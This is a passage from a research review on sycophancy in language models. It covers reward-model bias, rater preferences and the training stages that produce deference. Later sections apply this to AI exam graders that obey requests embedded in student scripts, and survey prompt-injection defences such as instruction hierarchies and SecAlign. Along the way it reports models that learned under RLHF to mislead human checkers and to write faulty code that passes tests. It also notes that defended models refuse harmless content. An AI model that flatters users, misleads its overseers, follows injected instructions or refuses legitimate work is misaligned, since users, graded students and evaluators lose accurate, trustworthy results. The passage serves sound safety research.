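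The researchers then used best-of-$N$ selection to check whether the tilt predicts behaviour. A model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger $N$ means more optimisation without any training. Selection depends only on how the answers rank. In the running example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the highest-scoring of four answers is an agreeing one 76% of the time, however small the reward gap is.

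As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. Some of this match between tilt and sycophancy is built in, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. But the answers came from a different model that had no instruction to flatter or correct, so the result shows that a tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to more natural ones. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

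The 30% to 40% figure is less solid. An instruction to support the user changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and a reward model might score a warmer or more confident tone higher. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Their prompt types include some in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt is a question about the model's favourite colour. If the figure includes such prompts, part of it does not reflect agreement with false beliefs.

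The theory applies directly to a teacher who says a wrong answer is right, because that teacher is a user with a false belief. To extend it to a student's request inside a script, someone would have to show that raters reward granting such requests.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

A reward model's bias toward agreement is only indirect evidence about raters, since the model may have learned their preferences badly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied raters' choices directly. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons collected by Anthropic, on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected which response raters chose. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

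Their other experiments show that the quality of the correction matters a great deal. They used 266 misconceptions to test the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had no internet access and had not written the prompts, so they probably had trouble recognising which answer was true.

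This evidence does not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement very well. If most users are right most of the time, good answers will usually match their views, and a rater who cares only about accuracy will seem to prefer agreement. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and then score how far each answer agreed, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, across about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The margin below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

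| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Overall margin (points) | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement on average, but only modestly, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts. When its users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such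 claims. Chatbot Arena's users also preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points, when they made an invalid claim but signalled that they were open to criticism.

The contrast on moral claims fits the conjecture that bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. But HH-RLHF's raters, who judged as if they had written the requests, showed a larger overall margin than Chatbot Arena's users. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so only an experiment that varied who did the rating could establish whether the conjecture is right.

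Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Preferred answers agreed with a claim that needed correcting more often than rejected ones did, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because the two answers didn't differ on this in at least 80% of pairs. Among the pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault, the reported shares imply that raters chose the faulty answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

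Those are roughly the mixed pairs that the theory concerns, and optimisation could turn even a 58% preference into a large effect. A reward model that learned this preference as a uniform gap would have a tilt of about 0.32. At strength 4, a model that started at 30% agreement would reach about 60%. At Chatbot Arena's rate, it would reach about 50%, and at Community Alignment's it would barely move. These figures are rough because real rewards vary across prompts and answers. The labels are also noisy. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other models, any two graders agreed on whether an answer had the fault only 71% to 78% of the time. Random labelling errors would pull the rates towards 50%, so the true preferences could be stronger. So the small margins are weaker evidence against the mechanism than they appear, at least for two of the three datasets.

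Raters also punished the opposite mistake, challenging a valid claim. Preferred answers were less likely to do this, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Each gap is larger than the one for unwarranted agreement in the same dataset. Disliking wrongful correction isn't a bias, but it could still cause trouble if the reward model generalises from it too broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern that a dataset full of valid claims may favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. They did not train models on these comparisons, so whether this happens is unknown.

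Raters with no preference for agreement can also reward false answers because they fail to notice the errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 points on the passages and 18.3 points on the programs. The models had learned to argue better for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. No user had asked for or asserted the wrong answers, so this was a failure to weigh evidence rather than deference.

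The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product involved user ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, as one would expect if the ratings favoured agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites later research in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use them again.

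The theory easily accounts for this sequence because when developers add rewards together, the tilts add in proportion to their weights. To use invented numbers, if the main reward has a tilt of −0.3 and the ratings have a tilt of +1.0, the total is −0.04 when the ratings get 20% of the weight and +0.09 when they get 30%. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment of several combined changes. But if the explanation is right, the older reward signal was restraining sycophancy, and the episode is evidence against blaming preference training as such.

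### When a rubric supplies the preference

A reward can favour agreement without any human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a grader that marked each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because they seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. For each value, one rubric emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite.

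After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, and models trained on the counterpart rubrics did so on 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained on a neutral rubric was at 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from the emphasising rubrics raising inappropriate agreement and the rest from the counterparts lowering it. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 pairs and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

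The effect is modest given how directly some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favored answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", so a grader that gave such answers high scores was applying the rubric correctly. Making graders less deferential wouldn't fix this problem, because an impartial grader using the same rubric would produce the same training signal.

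When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some of them, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a model agree when it shouldn't, but it doesn't measure how often the rubrics developers use have this effect.

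## At which stage of training deference appears

Testing whether preference training causes deference requires checkpoints from before and after that stage, which most developers don't release. In the second half of 2026, four research groups ran the comparison on models whose developers do release them. All four tested models as assistants replying to a user, not as graders applying a rubric to somebody else's work, so the results are evidence about where deference comes from but not about how much it affects marks.

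### The dispute over base models

Researchers were already arguing in 2022 about whether pretrained models show deference before any later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in base PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and more of it after instruction tuning. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

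Yao and colleagues think part of the problem is that researchers count how often a model changes its answer. That count mixes two things, how far a claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measured the two separately on 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions twice, once with the question alone and once with a sentence in front claiming that a particular option was right. The researchers read off the probability of each option letter and calculated:

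$$\text{firmness} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{firmness} - \ln\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

$a$ is the model's own answer, $x$ is the option the claim names, and $p_0$ and $p_s$ are probabilities without and with the claim. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model gives the correct option a probability of 60% and a wrong option 30%, a firmness of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. A user then claims that the wrong option is right, and the probabilities become 36% and 54%. The push is about 1.1, which exceeds the firmness, so the model changes its answer. A second model, trained from that base, starts at 98% and 1%, a firmness of about 4.6. The same claim moves it to 80% and 19%, a push of about 3.1. The second model keeps its answer even though the claim pushed it almost three times as far, so a benchmark that counts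 changed answers would score it as more resistant.

Real models behave much like this. Post-training (everything after pretraining) made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice 2 to 20 times larger, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The released models changed their answers less often than their base models did, but the claims generally shifted their preferences between answers at least as much.

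### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a claim from a professor moved the answer further than the same claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. For ten such comparisons, they checked whether the same source had more influence in both the base model and its released descendant. It did in 196 of 200 cases across all lineages and datasets. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, with later stages changing its strength.

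Not all of this movement is unwarranted deference. Mentioning an option without saying it was right had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. A professor's opinion is also evidence, at least on a question the model is unsure about, so ignoring it completely would also be a mistake.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user gave no reason and no alternative answer, three base models mostly kept their correct answers. (The researchers excluded a fourth, the Olmo 2 base model, because it stopped replying with a letter.) Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely. Even among the fifth they held most firmly, they dropped between 6% and 52%.

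Naming a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. When the user said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of those answers. Several released models changed their firmest answers almost as often as their least firm ones, which is hard to explain if they were weighing evidence. Qwen2.5's released model was the main exception, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

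This distinction only partly settles the older dispute. Perez and Wei measured agreement with an opinion already in the prompt, while many later studies measured whether models backed down after an objection. But nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests on different base models and still got a different result.

Deference in conversation seems to come from post-training, but not specifically from preference training. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint deferred most, and DPO reduced deference. In Olmo 2, deference increased with SFT, again with DPO, and again in the released model.

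### Little change on average at the preference stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case against blaming preference training. They ran three benchmarks on every major checkpoint of three open models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct maths or medical answer for an incorrect one when a user argues for a wrong answer. An opinion test from Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with a view the user expressed, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores personal advice for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The figures below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

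| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
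| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, and made no difference in one. The average change over all nine was about +0.3 points. We wouldn't expect such mixed results if preference training reliably taught models to defer.

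The 92% figure understates how much preference training sometimes mattered. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose from 72.1 in the base model to 84.8 after SFT and 92.0 after DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, but more than a third of the rise over the base model came during DPO. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, whose score rose on every benchmark. The largest increase after SFT came during RLVR, after preference training, when Olmo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points.

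SFT stands out most clearly on ELEPHANT, but reassuring someone who asks for advice is very different from marking an exam. In an extra test closer to adjudication, models read posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and decided whether each writer was at fault. Tülu 3 sided with the writer 95.2% of the time after SFT and 99.1% after DPO. SmolLM3's rate fell from 81.7% to 54.2%, and at most 6.5 points of that drop came from an increase in responses without a verdict. These rates could reflect leniency as well as deference, because a model that never blames anyone would also side with every writer.

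Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples activated it about equally on average in two of the three families, and preference examples activated it somewhat more in Olmo 3. But SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that activated it most in each family were all SFT datasets. They conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

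This is much weaker evidence than the benchmark results. For two of the three families, the top-scoring dataset consisted of maths problems about characters such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children swimming, which have little to do with agreeing with a user. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the stages, since in preference training models learn from the difference between two answers. The preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three families, so by that measure the preference data did push towards sycophancy.

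A bigger difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. A deferential SFT checkpoint might be copying deference that preference training taught another company's model. Testing the student model's checkpoints can't rule this out.

### A large rise from neutral-looking pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, got a very different result for one of the same models. They asked Olmo 3 7B factual multiple-choice questions and objected to its correct answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to flat statements that the answer was wrong. None of the objections named an alternative answer. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT, 32% after DPO and about 33% after RLVR.

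Nothing in the DPO data obviously teaches deference. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none of which shows the model wrongly backing down. A language model scored every pair for agreement with the user's position and found it in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. If the amplification theory is right, training on this data should therefore reduce agreement with false beliefs.

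The explanation Blank and colleagues offer is that the behaviour came from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the first abandons 13.6% of its correct answers and the second 0.6%. When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is:

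$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Here $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected writers would produce answer $y$. DPO moves the student towards whatever the preferred writer does more often than the rejected one, including things nobody meant to teach. For abandoning a correct answer, the researchers approximate this reward by the logarithm of the ratio of the two writers' rates, which is about 3.1 for the Qwen pair. The experiments suggest that training on ordinary prompts carries over to arguments with a user, which are almost absent from the data, but the formula doesn't explain why.

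To test the idea, the researchers trained new students on answers from different pairs of writers, with both writers in each pair from the same model family. They trained on several pairs both ways round. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Each student in the table below started from the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint, which had a rate of 12.5%.

| Preferred writer (its own rate) | Rejected writer (its own rate) | Student's rate |
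|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

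The difference in sycophancy between the two writers matters more than how sycophantic the preferred one is. Olmo 2 32B gives way twice as often as Qwen3-32B, but a student trained to prefer it over the even more sycophantic Olmo 2 7B ended up giving way slightly less often than before training. The Olmo 2 pair also helps to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size. The larger model is more sycophantic in the first two pairs in the table, but the smaller model is more sycophantic in the Olmo 2 pair, and the student still followed the more sycophantic writer.

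The last pair doesn't fit, because Qwen3-14B defers slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet training the student to prefer it roughly doubled the student's rate of deference, and reversing the labels halved it. Some other difference between a stronger and a weaker writer must matter too. The account is probably right that the writers are the source, but this one test of sycophancy doesn't measure everything the student learns from them.

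Swapping the labels on the original Qwen pair lowered the rate to 0.6%, but this wouldn't be a usable fix. The student's score on the full question set fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice. It still deferred 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong alternative.

For Tülu 3's DPO data, a pool of models wrote the answers and GPT judged them. With that data, the rate of deference fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's starting checkpoint and prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, and the rate rose to 27.0%. DPO can therefore reduce or increase deference, depending on which models wrote the answers.

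Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers produced rates at least as high as DPO's, while imitating the preferred answers alone produced 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. The effect doesn't depend on a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible didn't reduce it, and a random sample of 75,000 of the Qwen pairs was enough to reproduce it.

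This is good evidence that preference training can make a model more deferential, but not that human feedback does, because no person chose between the answers in the Qwen pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs.

### Why the results for Olmo 3 differ

Yang and colleagues found a 3.3-point rise for Olmo 3 on SycEval at the preference stage, while Blank and colleagues found a 19-point rise. Both tests are meant to measure how often the model abandons a correct answer, but they differ in several important ways.

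The wording of the objections probably matters most. Every SycEval objection names a wrong answer, while none of the 11 objections behind the 12% and 32% figures does. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a wrong option, and the model gave way to them 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The rate after SFT left little room for DPO to raise it, so testing only such objections could make DPO appear to have no effect.

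SycEval wasn't at that ceiling overall because half of its questions are maths problems, on which the model gave in less often. The overall figure hides a rise at DPO from 46.9% to 53.5% on maths problems and a fall from 86.7% to 82.2% on medical questions.

Half of the objections in SycEval came before the question, when the model had no earlier answer to abandon, so those cases measured deference to a claim in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that behaviour in every base model they tested, so there is less reason to expect it to rise sharply at the DPO stage.

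The studies also choose questions differently. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, drawn from the 7% of a large test set that met this condition. These questions are mostly easy and are the same for every checkpoint. SycEval's rate covers whichever questions a given checkpoint gets right. If training helps a model answer some harder questions correctly but with little confidence, those answers enter the calculation and can raise the rate even though nothing else has changed.

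Blank and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell whether the 12% rate after SFT was already higher than the base model's. Yang and colleagues did test them, but their conversational prompt for base models ended with the words "Revised Answer:", and a model that continues text will tend to supply a revision after that cue. The high SycEval scores for base models are therefore weak evidence that pretraining teaches models to give way under objection. The opinion test doesn't have this problem, and base models scored about 72% on it, well above the neutral 50%.

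In both studies, preference training made Olmo 3 defer more and Tülu 3 defer less. Yao and colleagues also found a drop for Tülu 3, using different questions and a different measure. It is fairly safe to conclude that preference training can raise or lower deference, depending on the data. SFT checkpoints also defer before any preference training of their own, although how much they defer depends heavily on the test. Neither result fits the simple account in which preference training creates deference.

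### How often a model gives way, and on which cases

The fourth study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers far more of the training process. It followed 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. Its task is also closer to adjudication. The model read a short account of something the narrator did, such as giving peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly peanut allergy, and had to rule it wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint started from the same position. A user then disagreed, objected or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

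Huang and Cai used the neutral remark as a control and counted as deference only the additional reversals that pressure caused. The control mattered because, at one point in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, the model reversed the planted verdict 46% of the time after a remark that applied no pressure.

In most lineages, an opposing opinion already raised the reversal rate before post-training began, but the effect appeared at different points. In Olmo 3 7B, it was 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and 59 points 2,000 steps later, just after the developers had introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B showed the effect from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect was small until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the base model and the released model, the effect changed by 11 points in the typical lineage,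 rising in some lineages and falling in others.

The Olmo 3 result is a reason for caution about the term "base model", because if developers put instruction data into the later part of pretraining, a base model's deference may come from that data and not from ordinary text. Olmo 3 also began to give way to bare objections during that part of pretraining, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly withstand them. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one used factual answers that the model had chosen and the other mostly used moral verdicts that the researchers had planted. A model may well be more likely to abandon a planted verdict that it would not have given itself.

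Post-training had a much clearer effect on which cases a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the released model's pattern, after allowing for verdicts that were unstable even without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different model trained from the same Llama base removed only 19%. The DPO checkpoint did better partly because it is close to the finished model. But for the instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, predicting from the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the error and predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 92%, so preference training changed which cases were vulnerable.

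Related models can differ greatly. On the peanut cookies, a user's opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own instruct model, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the chance rose from 49% to 60%. The researchers also tried to identify the fifth of cases on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list based on the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct and one based on a related model was 50% correct, compared with 20% for random selection. If marking works the same way, an exam board would have to check for weak spots again after switching AI graders, even if both graders came from the same base model and had similar average scores.

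## Mistaking text under review for an instruction

The studies of training stages measured deference to a user, but a request inside an exam answer comes from a student. The main rival explanation of the results in *The Compliance Paradox* is that the grader fails to distinguish its instructions from the material it has to assess, so it treats the student's request as part of the task. On this explanation, the grader has no tendency to please either the user or the student. Nagl lists obeying instructions embedded in an answer among the known weaknesses of AI graders. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection, and most of the evidence comes from their work on defences against it.

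### Instructions and data

An instruction is text that the model should carry out, while data is text that the model should process as an instruction directs. The same sentence can be either, depending on where it appears. If a teacher's rubric contains the sentence "1 counts as a prime", the grader should mark by it, but if a student's script contains that sentence, the grader should treat it as a claim to be marked.

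Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They gave a model a task and a text to work on, then added a harmless, unrelated question to one or the other. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the question asked for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" should appear in the output when the question belongs to the task, but not when it belongs to the passage. The separation score is:

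$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{questions answered in the task but not in the text}}{\text{questions answered in the task}}$$

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are in the task, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the text, its score is 20/80, or 25%. The nine models in the study scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four in five of the questions it should have treated as text.

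In the crow example, GPT-4 also classified the sentiment correctly. A grader that returns a single number can't do both jobs, so these scores don't show how often it would follow a student's request instead of the rubric.

Models make this mistake partly because they receive the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, usually with markers between its parts. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out that a conventional model first converts each token into a vector of numbers, and the same token gets the same vector wherever it comes from. The model has to infer from the markers and the context whether the teacher or the student wrote it. Other computer systems don't leave this to inference. Processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that nothing stored there runs as an instruction.

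### How imitation alone could cause the fault

Most SFT examples pair an instruction with an answer that carries it out. If the examples rarely include a request that the model should read but not carry out, "carry out any request in the prompt" fits them as well as "carry out the user's requests". A model could learn the broader rule even if no one ever preferred a compliant answer to a non-compliant one.

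Models can make this mistake without any preference training. For *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned plain pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary examples. Special markers separated instructions from data, and the prompt explained which was which. On one security test, the models still followed instructions in the data 45.6% of the time on average. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama-7B model did so 75% of the time after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on the most effective of their simpler tests.

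GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers in the *ASIDE* training data, so the models trained on them could have picked up some trait from a preference-trained model. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, student models picked up sycophancy this way from the models that wrote their training data. But there is some evidence that following cues in a prompt and giving way to a user are separate behaviours. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 followed hints most after SFT and less after DPO, whereas Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 abandon more correct answers when users objected.

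### Teaching models to rank their sources

OpenAI's early response was *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which ranked the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above text from websites and other tools. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranking ones. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if any instruction that didn't fit were absent. They used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so here RLHF helped fix the problem. The model became more resistant to misuse in every evaluation, including kinds of misuse absent from its training, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

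Wallace and colleagues treated tasks such as summarising differently. They argued that the text to be summarised contains no legitimate instructions, so the model should treat all of it as data. Marking mostly works the same way. A student may cross out one attempt and ask the marker to read another, but the exam's rules determine whether the marker should.

This exception turns out to matter for grading. The general rule, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state it in *IH-Challenge*, narrows down the acceptable responses one source at a time, from the highest rank to the lowest:

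$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$B_{i-1}$ is the set of responses that the higher-ranking sources allow, and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies the next source. Suppose a rubric supports any mark from 12 to 14 for an essay, and the essay contains a request for 14. The rubric allows that mark, so a grader that applied the rule to the request would have to give it. A request for 18 would have no effect. To be fair to other candidates, a grader has to give the essay no authority, rather than a low rank.

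Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLVR to train GPT-5 Mini on artificial conflicts. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attempts to the model. A score designed to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Users might slightly dislike a model that ranks its sources strictly, but training on narrow artificial tasks could also have made its style worse. Other researchers have divided the ranking into more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five, with data and tool outputs at the bottom.

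### Using preference training as the cure

*SecAlign* uses DPO to train a model not to mistake text in its data for an instruction. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary example with an instruction and some data, and added an unrelated instruction to the data. The preferred answer responds to the original instruction, and the rejected answer responds to the added one. Nobody had to compare the answers, because the researchers knew which was right from how they had built each pair.

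After this training, the Llama-7B model's rate of following the wrong instruction fell from 75% to 0% on the simpler tests. Training on the rejected answers as well as the desired ones seems to have been important. On harder tests, where software searched for text that would defeat the model, training only on the desired answers left failure rates of 27% and 45% in two instruct models, compared with 1% and 8% for *SecAlign*. Both models had been vulnerable even after their developers' own later training. The researchers conclude that training on human preferences and training against this fault are "orthogonal", meaning that the first is no substitute for the second.

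They also ran a test without any attempt at manipulation, asking Llama 3 8B Instruct to rewrite instructions more clearly. In the 50 cases they inspected by hand, the original model treated the instruction as text to rewrite only 16% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence for confusion, since the user had said what to do with the text. The defended model treated it as text to rewrite 52% of the time, so it had still not fully learned the distinction, despite its near-perfect security scores.

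The results can depend heavily on how the training pairs are made. The follow-up, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama 3.3 70B, which originally followed the wrong instruction in 99.7% of cases on a test built from the same harmless questions as the separation score. Training cut this to 4.0%. But when the added instruction always appeared in the same position during training, the model learned to ignore whatever was in that position, including real requests from its user. Its success rate on one set of office-style tasks was then 15.5%, compared with 84.5% when the position varied. When GPT-5 wrote the training answers instead of the model itself, the failure rate after training was 36.2% rather than 4.0%, even though the method and prompts were the same.

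*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer data set that comes close to what a grader has to learn. It contains 9,544 pairs, each built from two instructions that ask the model to process each other. In one, the system message says to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside tags. A program generates both this answer and the rejected one. The model learns to treat the higher-ranking message as a procedure and everything in the lower-ranking one as material for it, much as a grader should apply a rubric to a script.

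They measured each model's performance with conflicting instructions as a percentage of its performance without conflicts. DPO on these pairs raised this figure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, on benchmarks with quite different conflicts, while average performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than two points. They didn't test the models against people or software adapting to the new defence.

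*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained with *SecAlign*, a preference-training method, learned to react to certain words in a security context and then refused harmless content that contained them. A grader with this habit might refuse to mark a good essay on computer security.

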